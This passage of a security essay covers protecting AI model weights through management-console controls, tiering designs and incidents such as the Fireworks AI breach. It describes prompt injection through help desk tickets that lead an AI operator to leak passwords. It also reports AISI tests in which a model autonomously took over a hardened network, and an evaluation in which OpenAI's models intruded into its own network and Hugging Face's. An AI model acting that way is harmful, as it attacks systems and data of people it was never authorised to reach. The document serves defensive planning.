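Signing jobs does not protect a host if an attacker can send it commands another way, such as through remote sessions that the same agent allows. If the signature check is part of the vendor's agent, the vendor can disable it with an update, so the program that verifies signatures should come from another source. Signed code can also be malicious if a reviewer misses a malicious line or an attacker alters the software before it is signed, as happened at SolarWinds.

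The main drawback of requiring a second person to review and sign commands is delay. An engineer can't run a command on 200 servers at three in the morning unless a reviewer is awake to sign it. That would be intolerable for an office help desk, but it seems acceptable for a cluster whose configuration changes a few times a week.

### Limits on hosts per hour

Petri advises Intune administrators to try a risky change on a pilot group first and never to assign it to all devices at once. This helps guard against mistakes, but an attacker with a stolen login has no reason to follow it. To stop an attacker, the console has to enforce a limit that the account making the change can't raise.

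An hourly limit on wipes causes almost no disruption, since even a large company seldom loses ten laptops in an hour. At ten wipes an hour, Stryker's attackers would have erased 30 devices in three hours instead of about 80,000. Limits on updates are more disruptive. At 500 hosts an hour, an urgent security fix takes 20 hours to reach 10,000 hosts, so administrators will want an emergency override. Attackers will want to use it too, which makes it a good candidate for two-person approval.

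An attacker who controls the server can ignore a limit set inside the console, just as they can ignore an approval requirement there. Limits of this kind also do little against theft, because an attacker may need only one host.

### Logs outside the administrators' reach

Logs that the attacker can't edit let defenders notice an attack and work out afterwards what happened, but they don't block any of the four routes.

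In Perez's guide, Intune's logs go to Microsoft's monitoring service, which checks them every five minutes for high-risk operations. Other rules detect new Global Administrators. At the average pace of the Stryker attack, about seven wipes a second, the attackers could have erased some 2,200 devices between two checks, so alarms can't replace a limit on wipes. Five-minute checks may be fast enough to interrupt the theft of model weights, because copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours. They are too slow to prevent the theft of an SSH key, which takes a second.

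If Intune's administrators also control the monitoring service, an intruder using one of their accounts may be able to disable alerts or delete the evidence. It is safer to send a copy of the logs to storage run by separate administrators, where nobody can delete a record for a fixed period. The console's own logs are also not enough, because they may be incomplete. F-Secure found that Salt masters kept no reliable record of the 2020 attacks. Records from the hosts can show what the console missed. If a host ran a script that the console never logged, that is strong evidence that an intruder controls the console's server.

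The storage is cheap compared with the staff who have to read the alerts at night.

### Accounts that belong to programs

Several of these controls don't work on automation accounts, because a program can't touch a security key or explain why it needs a role for the next four hours. Perez would list every program that can change Intune, find out who created it and what depends on it, and delete those that nobody can explain. The rest should have only the permissions they use, authenticate with certificates where possible, and get new secrets every 90 days. The permission that lets a program wipe devices deserves particular attention.

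The RMM+ extension for ScreenConnect, with its single shared key, had none of these protections.

### AI models as console operators

In November 2026, Kaseya (2026) advertised connectors that link AI models such as Anthropic's Claude to three of its products: the remote monitoring platform Datto RMM, the ticket system Autotask and the documentation store IT Glue. The connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to call functions in other software. They are in early access and come with 17 ready-made workflows. The workflows Kaseya describes for Datto RMM help technicians set priorities, check device health and keep patches up to date.

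Kaseya wants AI models to take actions as well as read data, and plans to offer its own AI agents in 2027. As evidence of demand, *Kaseya Expands Agentic IT Platform With MCP Servers, AI Skills* (Fairfield, 2026) quotes Matt Rose, a service provider who says he loses a "ridiculous" amount of time searching in Autotask and would like a tool that finds the data and acts on it.

Other connectors can already do more. Anthropic's *Automox* (2026), an entry in its connector directory, describes one for the device management firm Automox with 133 functions, including running policies and driving remote-control sessions. The connector for Syncro, another remote monitoring platform, is more restricted. Channel Insider's *Syncro Launches MCP Server for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot* reports that a technician must approve anything that creates or changes a record, and that the model can't exceed that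 technician's permissions.

Language models introduce a new danger because they receive both instructions and data as text and can mistake one for the other. If a model reads help desk tickets and can run scripts, the control graph has an arrow from anyone who can create a ticket by email to every host the model can reach. It also has an arrow from the company that runs the model to those hosts.

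The limits on such an operator should therefore hold even when the model obeys a stranger's ticket:

- It has its own account, so that the logs distinguish it from the technician, and the account can only read by default.
- It can't write scripts and run them. It chooses from jobs that people have already reviewed and signed.
- It has no access to hosts from which a path leads to the model weights.
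- The console or the host, not the model, limits how many machines it can change in an hour.
- It can't change roles, logs, approval rules or its own limits.
- A person approves each risky order after seeing the exact command and list of hosts, because the model's summary may be wrong.

Human approval is weaker than it looks on this list. A technician who has approved 200 harmless requests today will probably not read the next one closely. Someone else can also approve requests using an approver's login. Intune refuses approvals from programs, but an AI agent using a browser where an approver is logged in would look like that approver. Syncro's rule about permissions doesn't help much if the user is a top administrator.

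Read-only access is also risky, because providers often keep passwords in their documentation and an attacker could submit a ticket that tells the model to include one in its reply. A model that reads outside tickets should not also be able to read secrets and send messages without a check.

### The controls against four attacks

The table assumes that the organisation had set up each control properly and, for Stryker, that the anonymous accounts of the wipe are right. None of the four attacks came through a vendor's update, as the SolarWinds attack did, so a control that looks weak or strong here might perform differently against that kind of attack.

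| Control | SaltStack, 2020 | Kaseya, 2021 | Stryker, 2026 | ScreenConnect, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console off the public internet | Stopped: strangers could not have reached the master | Stopped, if the firewall also covered the agent download page | Limited: rules on login locations might have blocked the intruder, who also had a foothold inside | Not affected: ConnectWise hosted the consoles |
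| Phishing-resistant login from dedicated workstations | Not affected: the flaw needed no login | Not affected: the flaws bypassed the login | Stopped, if the attackers used a stolen password; limited, if they stole a session | Not affected: the extension bypassed the login |
| Just-in-time access | Not affected: the attackers used no administrator's role | Not affected, for the same reason | Limited: the attackers might have activated the role or waited | Not affected: the extension ignored roles |
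| Roles limited to groups of hosts | Not affected: control of the master covered every minion | Not affected: control of the server covered every client | Limited at best: a Global Administrator can get around the limits | Not affected: the extension ignored roles |
| Two-person approval in the console | Not affected: the attackers could have skipped it | Not affected: the attackers ran commands on the server | Limited: delay and more warning signs, but a Global Administrator can create the approver | Not affected, unless it also covered extensions |
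| Signed jobs that the host verifies | Stopped, if the signing key was not on the master | Stopped: the false hot-fix would have had no valid signature | Not affected: the devices' built-in wipe function does not check the company's signature | Stopped, if the client refused all unsigned commands |
| Enforced limit on hosts per hour | Not affected: the attackers controlled the master | Not affected: the attackers controlled the server | Limited: about 30 devices at ten an hour, if the attackers could not lift the limit | Limited, if it covered extensions: the intruder reached almost 100 computers in 10 minutes |
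| Logs that administrators can't alter | Limited: records from hosts would have shown what else the attackers ran | Limited: better evidence, but probably too late to prevent encryption | Limited: an alarm after perhaps 2,200 wipes | Limited: easier to find the rogue clients afterwards |

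## How an AI lab can tier its own security tools

An AI lab has to decide which tools may run on the hosts that hold its model weights. It can choose one of four broad designs or combine them.

### Four designs for the hosts that hold the weights

| Design | What it protects against | What incident responders lose | Staff cost | Arrows that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared console: one for the whole fleet, guarded as tier zero | Weak logins and careless administrators | Little, though fewer of them may log in | High: every operator works under tier-zero rules | Vendor, identity provider, hosting provider |
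| Separate consoles: one console or tenant per tier | A login stolen from the office console | A single view of the fleet | A second team, with its own night cover | Vendor, hosting provider, and the identity provider if the tiers share it |
| Report-only sensors: they send telemetry but accept no remote commands | A takeover of the EDR console | Live response, and isolating hosts or collecting files from the console | Low, plus the work of reaching hosts another way | Vendor, if it can update the sensor; identity provider, through the configuration server; hosting provider |
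| Rebuilt hosts: no management agent, and new signed images instead of repairs | A takeover of any management console, and intruders who hope to stay | Any easy look inside a running host, and often the evidence | High at first, then moderate | Whoever builds and signs the images; identity provider, through them; hosting provider |

A shared console is the best of these designs for following an intruder, because it shows the infected laptop and the server reached from it together. But everyone who uses it needs tier-zero protection. In the invented lab, that would include 30 analysts and 15 device managers, most of whom probably work on office laptops. A flaw in the console would still expose the whole fleet, however carefully its operators log in. This design makes most sense for a lab so small that the same three people would run every console anyway.

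If the office and the cluster have separate consoles, an intruder who steals an office analyst's login can't use it on the cluster hosts. But the evidence of an intrusion is then split, with the infected laptop in one console and the odd server login in the other. Copying both consoles' records to one log store that has no power over any host mostly fixes this. Night cover is harder. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even before holidays. A small team can be on call overnight, but it can't watch the screen the whole time.

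If the same vendor runs both the office and cluster EDR tenants, an intruder at the vendor can reach both. Buying the cluster's EDR from a different company would remove the office vendor's access to the cluster through EDR, but the lab's staff would have to learn a second product.

Report-only sensors help only if the command function is missing from the sensor, not just switched off. The lab also has to stop the vendor from updating the sensor directly, for example by testing and installing each version itself. This delays new detections by some days.

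A stricter version uses data diodes, hardware devices that let data through in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes them in its proposed facilities for running trained models. A diode that carries telemetry out of the cluster would block all commands from the console, including those sent by an attacker. But stolen weights would travel in the same direction as the telemetry, so the lab should also limit the link's speed. At ten megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes about nine days.

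Responders who use report-only sensors can see a theft but can't stop it from the EDR console. They need another way to cut off a host, such as a network control that can only disconnect machines. A lab could safely give that control to many analysts, because the ability to disconnect a host would help a thief very little.

The last design, rebuilt hosts, works like this:

1. Engineers describe all the software on a host in files, and a build system turns them into an image, a complete copy of the host's disk.
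2. After a review, a separate signing system signs the image.
3. The host checks the signature when it starts and refuses any other image.
4. To change or repair the host, staff restart it with a new image.

The hosts run no agent that accepts commands, and most intruders lose their foothold at the next restart. But the build system now has much of the power that a console had. Anyone who gets a malicious line into a signed image has root on every host that starts from it. Staff also need to restart the hosts remotely, usually through a small control computer on each server's main board. Those control computers often have their own console, which needs the same protection as the one the lab removed.

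This design is hardest on incident responders. Restarting a host erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder, so responders need a way to copy the memory first. An urgent security fix also requires a new image and another restart, which can interrupt a training job running on thousands of chips.

Signed images and report-only sensors are probably the best choice for cluster hosts that rarely change. This combination would suit administrators' workstations less well, because people work on them and their software changes often. A separate console with very few operators is more practical for those workstations.

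### The invented lab, redesigned

The invented lab started with 116 people who had a path to the weights. Four changes bring this down to 18.

| Change | People it removes | People left | Yearly chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 116 | 69% |
| The help desk can't reset privileged accounts | 20 | 96 | 62% |
| A configuration administrator must approve every configuration change | 40 | 56 | 43% |
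| A separate EDR tenant with four operators covers the cluster hosts and administrators' machines | 26 | 30 | 26% |
| Administrators use dedicated workstations, under a separate device console with three operators | 12 | 18 | 17% |

The 18 are the six configuration administrators, the five identity administrators, the four EDR operators and the three operators of the new device console. Everyone else keeps their job and most of their tools. For example, the office EDR console still monitors the office laptops, but it no longer has a path to the weights.

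The first two changes remove 60 people without the lab having to buy anything. For the approval rule, the configuration server should check the approver's signature itself, because whoever administers the repository can forge an approval recorded by the repository's own software.

The dedicated workstations work only if the configuration server and the consoles refuse logins from any other computer. Otherwise, an administrator in a hurry will eventually log in from an office laptop, which puts the other 38 analysts and device managers back on the list. If each person gets two workstations in case one fails, the lab needs 36 machines, compared with 232 for the original 116 people.

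Report-only sensors could shorten the list further. Using them only on the cluster hosts would not remove anybody, because the four EDR operators could still take over a configuration administrator's workstation. Using them on the workstations as well would cut the list to 14 people and the yearly chance to 13%.

All of these percentages assume that the risks are independent. In the earlier phishing example, where one year in ten is bad, shortening the list lowers the yearly chance only from 10% to 8.5%, because a campaign is still likely to catch at least one of the 18.

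The workstations help more in that case because they have no email. If they cut each person's chance in the bad year from 10% to 1%, the yearly figure would fall to 1.7%. The lab should therefore not save money by shortening the list and leaving the remaining people on ordinary laptops.

Suppose the lab could also ensure that an attacker always needs two of the 18 people. The chance of that is one minus the chance that nobody is compromised and the chance that exactly one person is:

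1 − 0.99^18 − 18 × 0.01 × 0.99^17 = 1.4%

The 1.4% figure is a best case. Under the phishing assumptions, still with ordinary laptops, it is 5.5%. The redesigned lab also doesn't require two people on every path. Any of the four EDR operators can get root on a cluster host alone, and a configuration administrator logged in to the configuration server can bypass the repository. An identity administrator may be able to create the second account. To get close to 1.4%, the lab would have to make the hosts themselves reject any command that two people haven't signed, whichever console sent it.

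The count of 18 also leaves out researchers. In a real lab, they run code on cluster hosts, and some of that code has to load the weights. Changing the consoles doesn't affect this access, so the real list would be longer.

### How intruders reached Fireworks AI

All four designs leave a path into the lab from the hosting provider, the company that owns or runs the machines a lab rents. In October 2026, intruders reached Fireworks AI, which runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers, through such a provider.

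Fireworks was breached twice. In the first breach, which the company discovered on 6 October, intruders used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The second began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals attacked the provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach the development machines, where they ran an unauthorised workload that exposed more customer data.

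Fireworks said that intruders had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) connects that finding to the first breach, which involved stolen credentials, rather than to the hosting provider. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a summary by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news site DoNews, confirms that the data included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, but lists the data from both breaches together.

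This is one of the few public confirmations that intruders reached model weights, though "affected" may not mean copied, and the incident falls far short of the theft of a finished frontier model. Like the Salt miners of 2020, the intruders seem to have wanted something they could turn into money quickly, rather than the weights. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it, which has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day.

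Neither Greig nor Claims Journal reports which of the provider's systems the intruders used, so it is unclear whether a management console was involved. This makes little difference to the lab's map, because whoever runs the underlying machines can usually restart them, attach disks or read their memory. Some newer chips encrypt memory so that the machine's owner can't read it, but vendors generally don't guarantee that commercial products will withstand physical attacks.

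The damage also spread to Fireworks's customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how a key that the coding company Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from AI coding agents. Those records contained credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. A company that holds a lab's keys therefore belongs on the lab's map, even if it has no agent software on the lab's hosts.

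Cutting off such a company quickly is useful but may come too late. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that Fireworks first notified Notion, a productivity software company, on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the second breach. Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there a day later, but the data already stolen included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. Sending Fireworks less data would have protected Notion's customers better than the fast disconnection did.

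### GPT-6.2 Astra on a hardened network

A control graph contains only the arrows that somebody knows about. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that AI models can find others. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Experts had modelled the likely threats to the network and reviewed its design, and nobody had planted a way in.

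GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but needed 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, helped build the network, so its designers probably didn't overlook the obvious attack paths.

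Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences, but it had no security staff watching it, no cloud systems and no real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models had no login credentials.

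The setup error matters less for tiering than for most other purposes, because tiers are meant to contain an intruder who already has a foothold somewhere, which is roughly where the models started. The lack of defenders matters much more. The test provides no evidence on whether a team with good telemetry would have noticed and stopped the models, so it can't show how much a sensor on the cluster hosts is worth.

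The test weakens one argument for partial measures, that a longer path to the weights may slow an intruder down. If an AI agent can get through a whole hardened network for $168, a longer path adds little to the attacker's costs, so the lab gains more from closing the last path than from lengthening it.

A 15.4-hour attack that began at six on a Friday evening would end at about half past nine on Saturday morning, so four EDR operators who work office hours would miss all of it. If someone were on call and the sensors raised an alert early, the lab would have most of the night to react.

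OpenAI (2026) disclosed a July 2026 security incident in which the lab's own models, during an evaluation, intruded into its network and that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A lab should therefore include the AI agents it runs in its map of which systems can control which others. An agent with root on a host can control everything that host can control, whoever started the agent and for whatever reason.

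### Published standards and the highest security level

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defined five security levels. The lowest is for systems that can stop amateurs, and the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is for systems that could plausibly withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, one of the report's authors, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. Much of the work since then has focused on that level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a task force of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs.

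*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by the task force's leader and others (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), turns the idea into 43 controls that add to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The aim is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. A lab can separate its EDR tenants much sooner, so it has no reason to wait for later versions.

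RAND's design for secure inference data centres is more relevant to consoles, because its strict partitions and one-way links limit what any outside system can make a host do. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergency response and considers them feasible with proven technology. They are meant for running finished models, and training is harder to confine because researchers keep changing the code.

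Most labs face criminals more often than a foreign intelligence service's top-priority operations. RAND's third level, which covers criminal groups and malicious insiders, is a more realistic target for a small lab, and there is now work on a standard for it. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included RAND's talk on it in the programme of a workshop on AI data centres, along with talks on SL5 and a government framework. In July 2026 the agency also published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST, 2026), which examines threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations.

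### The cost to research and response

The main objection to this separation is that it slows people down every day to prevent something that may never happen. Suppose the invented lab's 40 engineers make 100 configuration changes a week, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The six configuration administrators would spend 25 hours a week on reviews, or about four hours each. The engineers would also have to wait for those reviews, which may slow the lab's work more than the time spent reviewing.

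A lab can avoid much of this review work, because most changes in a typical repository don't affect the cluster hosts. If only 20 of the 100 affect them, a separate repository for those hosts cuts the reviews to five hours a week. Researchers' experiments don't need to go through the configuration server if they run without root. The objection is stronger for teams that work on the cluster's own software, such as drivers or the programs that divide work among the chips, because they may need root on some machines many times a day. A lab can give them test hosts that never load valuable weights, but some faults appear only on the full cluster.

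Incident response has a similar problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that deciding to contain an intrusion is harder when containment means losing computing time, and that ordinary monitoring techniques may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster. If a lab rents 10,000 AI chips at a hypothetical $2 an hour each, stopping them all for 12 hours costs $240,000. If the weights are worth $100 million, stopping is justified when it has more than a 0.24% chance of preventing their theft.

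An alert with a 0.1% chance would fall below that threshold. If the lab had divided the cluster into ten separate sections, however, stopping one would cost only $24,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.024%, so responders could act on the same alert. Separation makes their most drastic option affordable, although it also takes away some of their tools.

Responders can do some of their work without a vendor's cloud. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company analysed the evidence from its July incident on its own machines, using GLM 5.2, an open-weight AI model. The attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed inside the company. A lab with report-only sensors could analyse its telemetry the same way. It should still decide in advance how outside experts would get access in an emergency. OpenAI brought in several after its incident, including CrowdStrike.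 Giving ten outside responders root would increase the invented lab's list from 18 people to 28.

Fireworks had to separate its systems in a hurry after the breaches. According to 杨's summary, the company withdrew excess privileges, closed network paths and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. It also temporarily switched off self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some of its services. A lab that makes similar changes in advance can test them first and schedule them for a quiet week.

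On balance, the objection is a good reason to keep the separated part small. Putting every researcher's laptop under rules that suit 18 administrators would be a mistake, and people who find the rules absurd will look for ways around them. Going by the invented figures, separating the hosts that hold the weights would take a few staff hours a week, some night cover and a few dozen workstations, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

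### An order of work for a small lab

A small lab here means a few dozen people who rent their machines and have perhaps one security specialist. A second EDR tenant is probably a poor investment for it, because nobody would have time to watch it. These steps need less staff:

1. Find every copy of the weights, including those in backups and on laptops, and delete the ones nobody needs. Each deletion can remove a whole branch of the map.
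2. Take the management consoles off the public internet and install urgent fixes fast. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) sums up its advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.
3. Block the help desk, or the contractor that does its job, from resetting administrators' logins, and give every administrator a security key.
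4. Keep the contractor's remote monitoring agent off administrators' machines and off any host that holds weights.
5. Give the administrators dedicated workstations. With three or four administrators, the lab can update the machines by hand and doesn't need another console.
6. Require a second person's approval for configuration changes on the hosts with weights, then replace those hosts from signed images instead of repairing them. Rented cloud machines already start from images, so this costs a small lab less than it sounds.
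7. List the keys that vendors and hosting providers hold, reduce what each key can open, and practise cancelling them.

If the lab can do only three of these in the first month, it should do the first three, which need mostly decisions and little new equipment.

### An order of work for a frontier lab

A frontier lab can afford all four changes from the redesign, and its model weights are valuable enough to attract state attackers. Its main difficulty is that some of the necessary work takes years.

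1. Order the slow things now. Buildings, hardware with better protection against the hosting provider, and trained staff take the longest, which is why the SL5 standard begins with them.
2. In the same month, stop help-desk resets of privileged accounts and require approval for configuration changes. In the invented lab, these two rules account for 60 of the 98 people removed.
3. Set up the separate EDR tenant and device console, with dedicated workstations. The EDR tenant needs at least five or six operators for round-the-clock cover. Two more than the redesign allowed for would raise the yearly chance from 17% to 18%, a small price for having somebody awake.
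4. Build a way to disconnect cluster hosts that doesn't depend on the EDR console, and test it. Only then should the lab replace the cluster's sensors with report-only ones, since doing it in the opposite order would leave responders watching a theft they can't stop.
5. Move the cluster hosts to signed images, perhaps when new hardware arrives, and keep the build and signing systems in tier zero.
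6. Use AI models to search for arrows that nobody has drawn. AISI spent two weeks doing this on a test copy of its own research platform and found several real problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. A lab should also use a copy, because an AI agent that looks for ways to take over the real consoles might succeed.
7. Rehearse a day without each console, each security vendor and each hosting provider, with the people who would be on call. The hosting provider is the hardest to do without, so a lab that rents its cluster may find that it first needs a second place to run its models.
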